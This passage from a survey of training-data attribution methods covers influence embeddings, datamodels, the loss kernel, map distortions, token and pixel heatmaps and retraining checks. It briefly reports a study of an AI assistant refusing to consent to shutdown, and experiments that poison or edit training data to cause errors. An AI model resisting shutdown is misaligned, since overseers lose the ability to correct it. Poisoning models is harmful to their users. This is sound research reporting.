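A simplified case shows what the embeddings add to activations. If only the last layer counts and the curvature is ignored, the similarity of two examples is

(f · f′) × ((y − p) · (y′ − p′)),

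where f is an example's last-layer features, p is the model's probability for each class, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An activation map could use the first factor. The second compares the model's errors, so two photographs with similar features land far apart if the model errs on them in opposite directions. Examples that the model fits almost perfectly all have embeddings close to zero, whatever they look like, so these maps are better at sorting errors than correct predictions.

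Wang and colleagues searched 5,000 ImageNet test images for clusters with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy, and found 25 such clusters. One contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images most harmful to this cluster all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

The model made 475 errors on a test set of news articles, and more than nine-tenths of them fell in nine low-accuracy clusters. These clusters contained 452 articles, of which the model classified only 3% correctly. One cluster consisted entirely of business articles that the model had labelled "world", which a simple table of true against predicted labels would also have grouped together, so the result is less impressive than it seems. The cluster of snakes and clocks is better evidence for the method because it contains examples with different labels.

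The researchers also planted a fault by adding a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group. They then trained a model to estimate age from the X-rays. The worst cluster of test errors came from that age group, and about 80% of the training images most harmful to predictions in that cluster carried the planted signal. But every training image from the age group carried the signal, so this result can't separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the label.

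On a synthetic benchmark, influence embeddings found 91% of the model's known blind spots. PlaneSpot, which clusters a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's activations together with the model's confidence, found 85%. However, 15% of the blind spots reported by the influence method were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. The differences are small relative to the reported variation.

### Datamodels

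Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, get their vectors by retraining instead of from gradients. They train many networks on random subsets of the training data and record each network's output on a chosen example. The output is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which training examples were present:

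output ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ,

where sⱼ is 1 if the subset included training example j and 0 if it didn't. The weights θ₁ to θₙ are the chosen example's vector. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

The toy model has three possible training sets of two examples. At x = 1, the model predicts 1.2 when trained on A and B, 1 when trained on A and C, and 0.8 when trained on B and C. The formula 1 + 0.2s_A − 0.2s_C gives all three predictions, so the weights are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

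Fitting datamodels takes a great deal of computation, although the same trained networks can be reused for every chosen example. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, at 17 seconds each on one GPU, or about 59 days of GPU time. They trained millions more on subsets of other sizes. The weights describe what the training procedure does on average, so a datamodel map may miss a quirk of a particular network.

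The size of the training subsets affects which relationships appear. For one test image, datamodels estimated from 10% subsets of the training data revealed a group of near-duplicates that datamodels from 50% subsets missed. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets bring out the effects of larger groups of examples. This is plausible for duplicates, because a random half of the data probably contains several copies, while a 10% subset may contain only one, which then has more effect on the prediction.

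To find clusters within each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers treated each image as a node in a graph, with stronger edges between images whose weights were more similar. They then used spectral clustering to cut the graph where the edges were weakest. Each cluster they show seems to contain one visually distinctive kind of image, but they chose the tightest clusters for display, so the rest may be less coherent.

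The researchers also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Images at one end of a direction shared features such as pose and colouring. The researchers identified the training images that mattered most to a direction, removed them and retrained. Accuracy fell for test images at one end and rose for those at the other. This is stronger evidence than how the clusters look, because it shows that the images at each end depend on the same training data.

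Datamodel vectors vary along many more directions than activations do. Ten directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations, while 500 accounted for only half of the variation in the datamodel weights. Some of the extra variation could be noise from estimating 50,000 weights per image, but not all of it, because even the 76th direction grouped images that looked alike. For activations, the directions after the tenth did not.

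### The loss kernel

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compare examples by slightly changing a trained network's parameters many times. If the losses on two images tend to rise and fall together, the network probably relies on the same parameters for both. The loss kernel is the table of covariances between these losses. To make maps, the researchers convert each covariance to a correlation R and use 1 − R as the distance between the two images.

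The changes are only partly random. The sampling program adds noise to ordinary training steps and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values, so the network stays close to the original and still works well.

The loss kernel is closely related to the influence function. If the parameters move by a small amount δ, the loss on z changes by about ∇L(z) · δ. The covariance of the losses on z and z′ is therefore about

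∇L(z)ᵀ C ∇L(z′),

where C is the covariance matrix of δ. The sampler moves far in directions where the training loss is flat and only a little where it is steep, so C is roughly proportional to the inverse Hessian, and the pull back to the original parameters acts as damping. The result is the damped influence score, apart from a constant.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* derives the covariance without this approximation. It averages the loss on a test example over all the sampled networks. As a training example gets more weight, this average changes at a rate of exactly minus the covariance of the two examples' losses. A positive covariance therefore means the training example is helpful. Since the covariance doesn't assume that losses change linearly, it can also reflect effects that gradients miss. In the toy model, B's gradient is zero, but its loss rises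 whichever way the slope moves, so it has a small covariance with the other losses.

The Bayesian method, which uses sampling, was about five times slower than EK-FAC, a curvature method, for a small image network, with similar accuracy in retraining tests, but about 100 times faster for the largest language model in the comparison. That comparison used only 18 queries, and with more queries EK-FAC's large initial calculation would add less time to each. Sampling accurately around a trained network is also difficult, and there is no settled way to choose the settings.

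The loss kernel doesn't distinguish between training and test examples. It can compare two images that the network never trained on, so closeness on its map doesn't mean that either image influenced the other.

#### The control experiment

Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 matters. If the network used separate parameters for the two tasks, the covariance between an addition problem and a division problem should be zero.

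Influence was close to zero for most pairs of examples from different tasks, and much larger within each task. The map showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster of division problems in which the first number was zero, so the answer was always zero.

The two tasks shared no input symbols, however, so a map based on the symbols alone would also have split them. The researchers left out division by zero, so the symbol for zero appeared in a division problem only if the first number was zero. Such a map could therefore have separated the third cluster too.

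#### The ImageNet map

The researchers then mapped 10,000 ImageNet validation images using the image classifier Inception-v1. The map had animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Among the animals, the images ran from dogs to primates to birds. Some neighbouring images were less related by category, such as a fluffy coat beside fluffy animals.

An early problem was that images with the same label had correlated losses simply because random changes to the network's final layer make them all slightly easier or harder to classify at once. The effect was so strong that the researchers could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network. They therefore removed all links between images with the same label before drawing the map, so the cluster of dogs comes from similarities between different breeds.

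Maps of the same network also vary with how strongly the sampler pulls the parameters back. With a weak pull, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours. With a stronger pull, they tended to belong to related categories in WordNet, the dictionary of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels. The published map uses a strong pull, so its agreement with WordNet partly reflects that choice.

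In another test, the researchers gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, and these images formed a separate cluster. Their losses also varied about twice as much as those of other images, probably because memorising a wrong label requires very precise parameter values.

### Grouping influential examples by topic

Kowal and colleagues group training examples by content rather than by influence pattern, then add up each group's influence. They find the groups with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic.

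The features used for grouping came from Gemma, a different language model from the one being explained. The groups therefore reflect how Gemma represents the text, and the influence scores determine only which groups rank highest.

The researchers studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and harmful opinions. When asked how to take revenge on someone, the model recommended an illegally bought weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers ranked the topics by ordinary influence on this answer and by Concept Influence. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of v · a, where a is the model's activation and v is the "evil" direction.

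| Ranking | Leading topics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence functions | legal terms, tax relief, culinary experiences |
| Concept Influence | slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, crime |

Kowal and colleagues attribute the first list to incidental content in the answer, such as its references to the law, but this doesn't obviously explain why culinary experiences are on it. The second list came mostly from the harmful half of the data. Removing its topics before retraining also made the model less "evil" than removing the first list's topics did.

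The top topic for Concept Influence reportedly scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top topic for ordinary influence, but that ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss. The comparison of topics also covers only one answer. Ordinary influence wasn't necessarily wrong, because it estimates what made the exact words of the answer more likely, and many of those words were about rules and purchases.

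Activations alone, without gradients, sometimes worked just as well. The simplest alternative takes the dot product of each training example's activation with v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,170 for Concept Influence. On a real dataset of conversations, training on only the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, and reduced the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. But the method sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked nothing like the test questions, as with mistakes in mathematics.

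### What UMAP preserves and distorts

Adam and colleagues drew their maps with UMAP, a popular method for projecting data onto a plane. UMAP links each example to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, then pulls linked examples together on the plane and pushes the others apart. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that UMAP and t-SNE, a similar method, tend to separate existing clusters well.

The forces depend mainly on which examples are neighbours, so the distances between clusters are unreliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret them anyway. The layout also starts from random choices. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that each run can give a slightly different plot and that the orientation of the groups is meaningless. In the ImageNet map, the position of the birds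 relative to the musical instruments is therefore weak evidence of how the network treats them.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose ten groups of test examples depend on ten separate sets of training examples. Their influence vectors are at right angles and, if equally long, equally far apart. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from each other, so any map must make some of the ten groups look more closely related than others. Datamodel vectors lose far more on a flat map, because their first 500 directions hold only half their variation.

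*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites evidence from genetic data that both methods often misrepresent clusters and neighbourhoods. It also cites well-clustered datasets whose clusters t-SNE failed to separate, so the data may contain groups even if the map shows none.

### Checking a cluster outside the picture

A better test of a cluster uses the original vectors. For the ImageNet map, Adam and colleagues took each image's 30 nearest neighbours according to the loss kernel, leaving out images with the same label. These neighbours shared WordNet categories more often than expected by chance. The calculation didn't use UMAP, so UMAP can't have created the pattern.

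Another option is to train a classifier on the original vectors to predict which group each example belongs to. The groups have to come from somewhere other than the map, because a classifier can easily learn to tell apart two halves of a single smooth cloud of points, even though there is no gap between them. *A Critical Analysis* calls a related mistake "double-dipping", in which researchers run a statistical test on data they have already used to make the projection.

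In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) avoided this by studying machines whose workings they knew exactly. They mapped 38,019 simple machines that all solve the same task of accepting or rejecting a string of symbols. Each machine's vector described how its parts respond when one input gets more weight, a measure similar to an influence score. The map had a large separate cluster of machines that send accepted and rejected strings through different internal states.

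The researchers could work out which machines did this from their rules, without the map. Simple linear classifiers recovered the distinction from the original vectors, and the first PCA direction correlated at −0.97 with a measure of how much the two kinds of string shared states. The classifiers show that the vectors contain this information, but not that there is a gap between the groups. A more direct test for a gap is to check whether each original vector's nearest neighbours mostly belong to the same group as it does.

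A cluster can pass all these tests without reflecting anything the network learned. For example, the ImageNet labels recovered from an untrained network would easily have passed. Drawing the same map for an untrained copy of the network is a useful control. With same-label links removed, the loss kernel's map of untrained Inception had almost no structure. Animals and objects began to separate by training step 710, and dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388.

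## Highlighting the influential words and image regions

The pictures so far treat each training example as one unit. If the conspiracy post in the wildfire scenario had been ten pages long, its score would not have shown which sentence mattered. There are two common ways to find the influential parts of a training example. One is to calculate how its influence score would change if a word or pixel changed slightly. The other is to split its gradient into a contribution from each word.

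### Slopes and sums

The score ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) depends on the training input x through the gradient ∇L(z). Differentiating the score with respect to x, while keeping the parameters and H fixed, gives

∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z),

which has one number for each pixel. A large number means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. A word can't change slightly, so for text the calculation uses the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* traces the idea to Koh and Liang, who used it in 2017 to design training images that cause errors, not to explain predictions.

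These slopes can be a poor guide to what matters. In the toy model, A's score for T1 is −0.25(x² − 2x), where x is A's input:

| Training example | Influence on T1 | Slope of the influence as x changes |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 2) | +0.25 | 0 |
| B (2, 2) | 0 | −0.5 |
| C (1, 0) | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Highlighting by slope would leave A's input dark, because A's score peaks at x = 1 and the slope there is zero. But setting that input to zero would remove A's influence completely. The same method would light up B's input, although B has no influence.

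Splitting the gradient avoids this problem. A language model's gradient for a training passage is a sum of contributions rₜ, one from each token position, so the score is

Σₜ ∇L(z_test)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ rₜ.

Each term sets the colour of one token, and the terms add up to the total score. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so its terms can also be split by layer.

### Linking test words to training words

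Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, combined a saliency map of the test text with influence scores for the training texts. For a film review, the method has three steps:

1. Find the word in the test review to which the probability of a label is most sensitive. Call this sensitivity s.
2. Calculate each training review's influence on s instead of on the loss. The score is −∇sᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), the rate at which s rises as review z gets more weight.
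3. Replace a word in an influential training review with a marker for an unknown word, giving an altered review z̃. The word's influence is the resulting drop in the score, −∇sᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z) − ∇L(z̃)).

The last step replaces the whole word, so it doesn't have the problem with slopes. But the altered sentence may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

For the review "i loved it!", the most sensitive word was "loved", and most of the top training reviews contained "love" or "loved". For one of the two models tested, the top reviews also included one calling a film "an ideal love story", where "love" refers to a genre. The other model, BERT, had no such match in its top five. Meng and colleagues say this explains BERT's better performance, but one sentence is weak evidence for that.

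The links are more useful when the model makes a mistake. One review began "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and went on to recommend low expectations. The model classified it as positive, and the most sensitive word was "best". The influential training reviews included "another best of the year selection", so the model had apparently learned to associate "best" with praise and failed to account for its different use here.

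Meng and colleagues tested the method by editing training texts to make BERT misclassify the test set. For each test text, they replaced words in influential training texts with synonyms, such as "flawless" for "perfect", choosing the edits that should most reduce the model's sensitivity to the right word. They then retrained the model.

| Edited training texts per test text | Accuracy on film reviews (2 classes) | Accuracy on news (4 classes) |
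|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 6.9% |

The researchers did not compare their edits with random ones. The film dataset has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so even one edit per test review could alter much of the training set. But general damage to the training set would push accuracy on two classes towards 50%, not towards zero, so the edits must have had a targeted effect. It is less clear that the highlighted words were responsible, because the researchers also tried synonyms for five randomly chosen words in each training text and kept whichever edit had the best score.

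They also used the method in reverse, adding edited training texts designed to correct errors on a development set. Test accuracy rose by about one point when they added four new texts per error. When they added too many, the model overfitted the development set and test accuracy fell sharply.

### Token heatmaps in large language models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied the token-by-token split to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Given a prompt and a completion, they searched at least 10 million training passages for those that most raised the completion's probability. They coloured the tokens of the top passages red for positive contributions and teal for negative ones.

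Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the study, explains that if a model splices together pieces of its training text, the most influential passages should express nearly the same thoughts as its output. The passages should instead be related to the output by theme if the model has learned more general concepts.

The heatmaps are easy to misread because they often highlight the token before the relevant one. For example, if the prompt is "The first President of the United States was" and the completion is "George Washington", the heatmap for a training passage containing "President George Washington" often highlights "President". The model predicts each token from the position before it, so the parameter update that makes "George" more likely occurs at "President". Grosse and colleagues also learned little from whether individual tokens were red or teal,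 and recommend the heatmaps mainly for finding the relevant part of a passage.

A further difficulty is that the contribution at one position contains information from the whole passage, because the activations there depend on earlier tokens and the output gradients depend on later ones. If the network gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the visualisation could highlight the full stop.

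The researchers therefore tried erasing tokens instead. A token has two roles in training, as something to predict and as input for later predictions, and they calculated the effect of erasing each role separately. For the first role, they shifted the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the completion more likely, and checked which tokens in the training passage also became more likely. This takes little computation, because one run of the model covers every token.

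The three calculations highlighted different words in the same passage. When "Water is composed of" was followed by "hydrogen and oxygen", the ordinary heatmap emphasised "of". Erasing inputs gave the highest influence to "water", and erasing predictions gave it to "hydrogen". All three results are valid because each formula measures something different.

Grosse and colleagues also usually left passages out of their published examples if the influence came from only a few tokens, because such passages often seemed irrelevant. They don't know whether these passages reflect errors in the calculation or real influence, so they may have left out some good matches. In the experiments with invented facts described earlier, averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens made it much easier to find the right documents.

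### Concentrated but diffuse influence

A small fraction of the passages had much of the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The influence may be even more concentrated than this, because many small positive scores could be noise that the negative scores would cancel.

Even so, no single passage explained an output. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. In the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. If a completion had a one-in-a-million chance without the relevant training data, making it nearly certain would take a total score of about 14, or 140 passages scoring 0.1 each, assuming their effects added up.

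Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages that the model could complete to test whether the method could detect memorisation, and the top-ranked training passages always contained the exact quotation. They found no such copying in the ordinary answers they examined, though they couldn't rule out subtler forms of memorisation.

Influence was spread almost evenly across the layers on average, but individual queries differed. It was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation. When the researchers counted only the middle layers, the top passages tended to match the query by theme. For example, one query was a sentence about how economists measure inflation, with "Consumer Price Index" as the completion. The top passage discussed several economic indicators but didn't mention that index. Methods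 that use only the last layer, such as representer points, could miss matches like this.

### Larger models and more abstract matches

The most striking comparison involved a response in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but were about church history or Israeli politics. For the largest model, one was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

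A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. The smallest model's influential example was a legal text about clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's was a calculation of average numbers of friends. The models differed less on simple facts, because even the smallest model's most influential passages often contained the answer.

The researchers also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. This evidence is more convincing than the lists because it compares scores for the same passages and doesn't depend on a reader's judgement of what counts as abstract.

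Grosse and colleagues took the shutdown example and two similar ones as evidence that the model was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data, rather than planning. They call the evidence against planning weak, because a general planning ability could come from a huge number of examples, none of which would stand out. The answers also came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores were for the model before fine-tuning, so the scores can't measure what fine-tuning contributed.

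### Word order

In the top passages for the George Washington query, phrases like "first President of the United States" consistently came before his name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote training passages about an invented fact: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." They calculated how much each passage would influence the model's prediction of the name.

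Rewordings of the fact had a strong influence as long as the name came last. Passages that put the name first had much less influence. Removing the rest of the fact from these passages didn't change their influence, so it apparently came only from repeating the name.

Translation showed the same effect. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had a score of 0.116 for a query to translate text into Mandarin. Putting the Mandarin before the English cut the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

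Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network mainly uses its lower layers to process words it has read and its upper layers to process words it is about to predict. An update to one set of layers would then do little for the other. However, they calculated the influence of these passages without training on them, so a full training run could still teach a model to use a fact in both directions.

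### What later work added

A later study, described in the section on graphs, partly supports this picture. It found correlated influence between questions needing the same kind of reasoning, which fits the finding that larger models draw on more abstract similarities. But according to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found documents supporting the answer among the top 500 for only 30–55% of factual questions, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. This makes the 2023 study's success with simple facts look less typical, although the two studies used different questions and searched only part of the training data.

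In controlled tests, Sindlinger and colleagues found that influential sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the exact fact or grammatical pattern in question. Their models were smaller than the smallest one in the 2023 study, so these tests can't confirm or refute the trend towards abstraction in larger models.

### One photograph, two highlights

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the slope method to photographs. It measures influence by the cosine between the training and test gradients, and colours each training pixel by

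∇ₓ cos(∇L(z_test), ∇L(z)).

Maps like this are noisy, so the researchers add random noise to the training image 50 times and average the results.

One experiment used an image classifier fine-tuned on photographs of 20 kinds of object, with some photographs showing more than one kind. In a training photograph of a person and a dog, the visualisation highlighted the person when the test image was of a person, and the dog when it was of a dog. A photograph of a cat and a person gave a similar result. An ordinary saliency map of the training photograph wouldn't depend on the test image in this way.

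The maps can also help explain errors. In one example, the classifier mislabelled a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other contained both a dog and a sheep, and the map highlighted the dog.

To test the maps, the researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and chose 50 test images. For each one, they took the 20 most helpful images from a set the network had not trained on. They kept only the most highlighted pixels of each image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and took one training step on the result. For comparison, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

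| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highlighted pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highlighted pixels did better than random ones at every level below 100%, although the difference at 70% could be due to chance. The maps therefore contain information about which pixels help. But the most highlighted 10% of pixels lowered the loss twice as much as the top 20%, which includes them. Images that are mostly a flat colour are unusual inputs, so some of these changes in loss probably come from the masking itself. The paper's introduction says the researchers validated the maps by retraining, but one extra training step is a much weaker test than retraining.

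In another experiment, they put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep, then trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows. The classifier often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard saliency method, highlighted the sheep in one of these test images, but couldn't highlight the square because the image didn't contain one. The most influential training image was a sheep with the square, and the map for that image highlighted the square.

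In a smaller task, the researchers then varied the proportion of dog images with a square from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the network more often misclassified ships with the square as dogs, and more of the strongest highlights fell inside the square. They used only five ships at each of 17 proportions, but the highlights followed the network's reliance on the square, which is better evidence than a single convincing map.

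### Patches and phrases

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a method that highlights the influential words and image regions in a training example. It inserts a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Kowal and colleagues used to find topics, into one of the model's layers. The autoencoder represents each word and each small square patch of the image by a few active features.

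MOSAIC then calculates how much each feature contributes to the training example's influence at each position. If P is the influence score and r is a feature's activation at one word or patch, the contribution is

r × ∂P/∂r.

This estimates how much the score would fall if the feature were switched off there. The paper puts a minus sign in front, so its positive values are harmful. Adding up the contributions over a phrase or image region gives the highlight. The estimate can be far off when the score doesn't change linearly. In the toy model, the same calculation for C's input gives −0.5, but setting that input to zero would change the score by only 0.25.

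Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on two models, using tasks in image captioning, chest X-rays and questions about pictures. Its features were much more localised than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For picture questions with the Qwen model, a feature was active over 12% of the image on average, compared with 69% for the ordinary autoencoder. However, MOSAIC trains its autoencoder to keep each feature within a few connected regions, so the neat highlights are partly a result of that training.

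A stronger test was to remove features and see whether the answer changed. With the Gemma model, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of answers to picture questions, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features. Keeping only the 64 most influential features preserved 75.0% of answers, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active. These results show that the model uses the influential features when it answers, but not that it learned to do so from the highlighted parts of the training examples. Yao and colleagues leave stronger tests that involve retraining the model to future work.

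They also removed the test image and recalculated the scores from the text alone. The rankings of features stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80 across six combinations of model and task. The rankings of training examples partly reversed, with correlations of −0.80 to −0.56. Unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero, so the reversal is surprising. The researchers interpret it as a change in which training examples support the answer, but MOSAIC ranks only preselected examples, and the selection could have affected the correlation.

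### When a highlight looks right

A highlight on a dog doesn't show whether the network learned from the ears, the fur or the collar, or whether it learned "dog" from that region at all. The red square was a helpful test because the researchers had put it there and knew what the network would learn, but they don't know this for an ordinary photograph.

Some saliency maps look plausible for any network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* cites earlier work in which certain maps barely changed after researchers randomised the network's parameters. The paper also cites evidence that gradient cosines pass this randomisation test when used to choose training images, but it doesn't report the same test for its pixel maps. A map's details can also come from the network's design. A vision transformer that divides images into 16-by-16-pixel squares produced maps with a visible grid.

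An odd highlight may still be accurate. For a photograph of a medicine bottle, one of MOSAIC's influential features corresponded to the wooden surface under the bottle. If many bottles in the training data stand on wooden tables, the model may have learned to use the table as a clue. Comparing a model retrained with the tables masked to one retrained with equally large areas of other background masked would help to show whether it had.

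## Whether the scores predict what retraining would do

Researchers can check an influence score by removing the training example and retraining the model. In 2017, Koh and Liang did this for a handwritten digit that a logistic regression had misclassified. They found the 500 training images with the largest scores and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

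Koh and Liang also got good results from a neural network with only 2,616 parameters that broke the formula's assumptions. Its training had not converged, and its loss curved downwards in some directions. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. To measure the actual changes, they removed each image in turn and continued training the network from its existing parameters for 30,000 steps, instead of retraining it from scratch.

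Another test used edits instead of removals. Koh and Liang used the influence formula to design invisibly small changes to training images of dogs and fish, then retrained the top layer of their classifier. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 correctly classified test images, and changing ten flipped all but one. But a network in which only the top layer is trained works like a logistic regression, for which the formula's derivation holds.

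For a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner, the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing a training image. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner for the calculation, the correlation between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining was 0.95.

### Larger networks and other examples

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the agreement extends to other networks. They started with a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, whose Hessian they could calculate exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

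They then repeated Koh and Liang's experiment with a similar small network. The scores were again accurate for the 100 most influential training images, but much less so for images around the 30th percentile of scores. Even among the most influential images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The ends of a ranked list may therefore be more reliable than the middle of a histogram or scatter plot, but a list can be accurate for one test image and not for another.

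For larger networks, Basu and colleagues compared predictions with retraining for the 40 most influential training images. These are the correlations for networks trained with weight decay, with the largest network at the bottom:

| Network | Digits, test image with highest loss | Digits, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
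| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Each number comes from a single test image, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. With 40 training images, a correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.51. The overall decline is clearer. Weight decay didn't always help, and some networks did better on CIFAR-10 without it.

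On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining results were too noisy for this to show that the scores were wrong. When Basu and colleagues continued training for the same length of time without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images still changed by 0.68. For datasets this large, Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images, because one image out of 1.2 million may have no measurable effect.

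### The same removal with another seed

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard asked whether the leave-one-out effect is stable enough to serve as the correct answer. They trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and four sets of random starting parameters. For each test image, they compared the scores of all the training images between every pair of networks.

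| Score | Rank correlation between networks | Overlap between the top tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, by retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% |

Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so the leave-one-out effects from one network gave almost no information about those from another. Changing the order of the training data or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) had similar results, with rank correlations of 0.05 and 0.12 for the leave-one-out effect.

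The task probably makes the instability look worse than it would on other tasks. The networks were at least 95% accurate, and removing one of 1,000 similar images from such an easy task may change almost nothing, so that the correlations are mostly between noise. More stable scores weren't necessarily better. Representer points and the two gradient similarity measures were the most stable but the worst at finding training examples that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

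### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts. Two are errors in the calculation. It only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian, and it treats a curved response as a straight line. For most neural networks they tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts, which come from differences between the formula and retraining:

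- A large network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch can end at a different one. The formula considers only solutions close to the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the parameters even closer to their trained values, much as if retraining stopped after a limited number of steps.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining for longer without an example then mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of the extra training.

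The toy model shows how extra training can make an example's effect look reversed. Suppose training stops early, at a slope of 0.5. If we train until the loss stops falling, the slope reaches 1 with A included and 0.8 without it, so A raises the slope. But if we compare only the 0.8 with the original 0.5, A seems to lower it.

Bae and colleagues showed that damped influence functions closely match the proximal Bregman response function, the quantity mentioned earlier in connection with damping. For removing a training example z from a network with trained parameters θ₀, it gives the parameters θ that minimise

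(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ₀)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference derived from the loss. When the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared difference between the outputs. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters.

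For the early-stopped toy model, with λ = 0, the minimum is at a slope of 0.2, so removing A lowers the slope from 0.5, which is the right direction. For the fully trained toy model, the result is a slope of 0.8, exactly what retraining gives.

Influence functions agreed with this quantity in tasks including image classification and language modelling, even where they failed to predict retraining. Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining. This defends the calculation convincingly, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the same function as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance. But it doesn't make the scores better at predicting retraining, because making a trained network worse on one example while preserving its other outputs differs from training a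 network without that example. The result also depends on which trained network is used, so it can still vary between seeds.

### When noise is larger than the effect

Suppose that removing a training example raises the loss on a test example by 0.01 on average, but that the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Comparing one run with the example to an independent run without it could easily give the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.005, half the size of the effect, would take about 200 runs of each kind.

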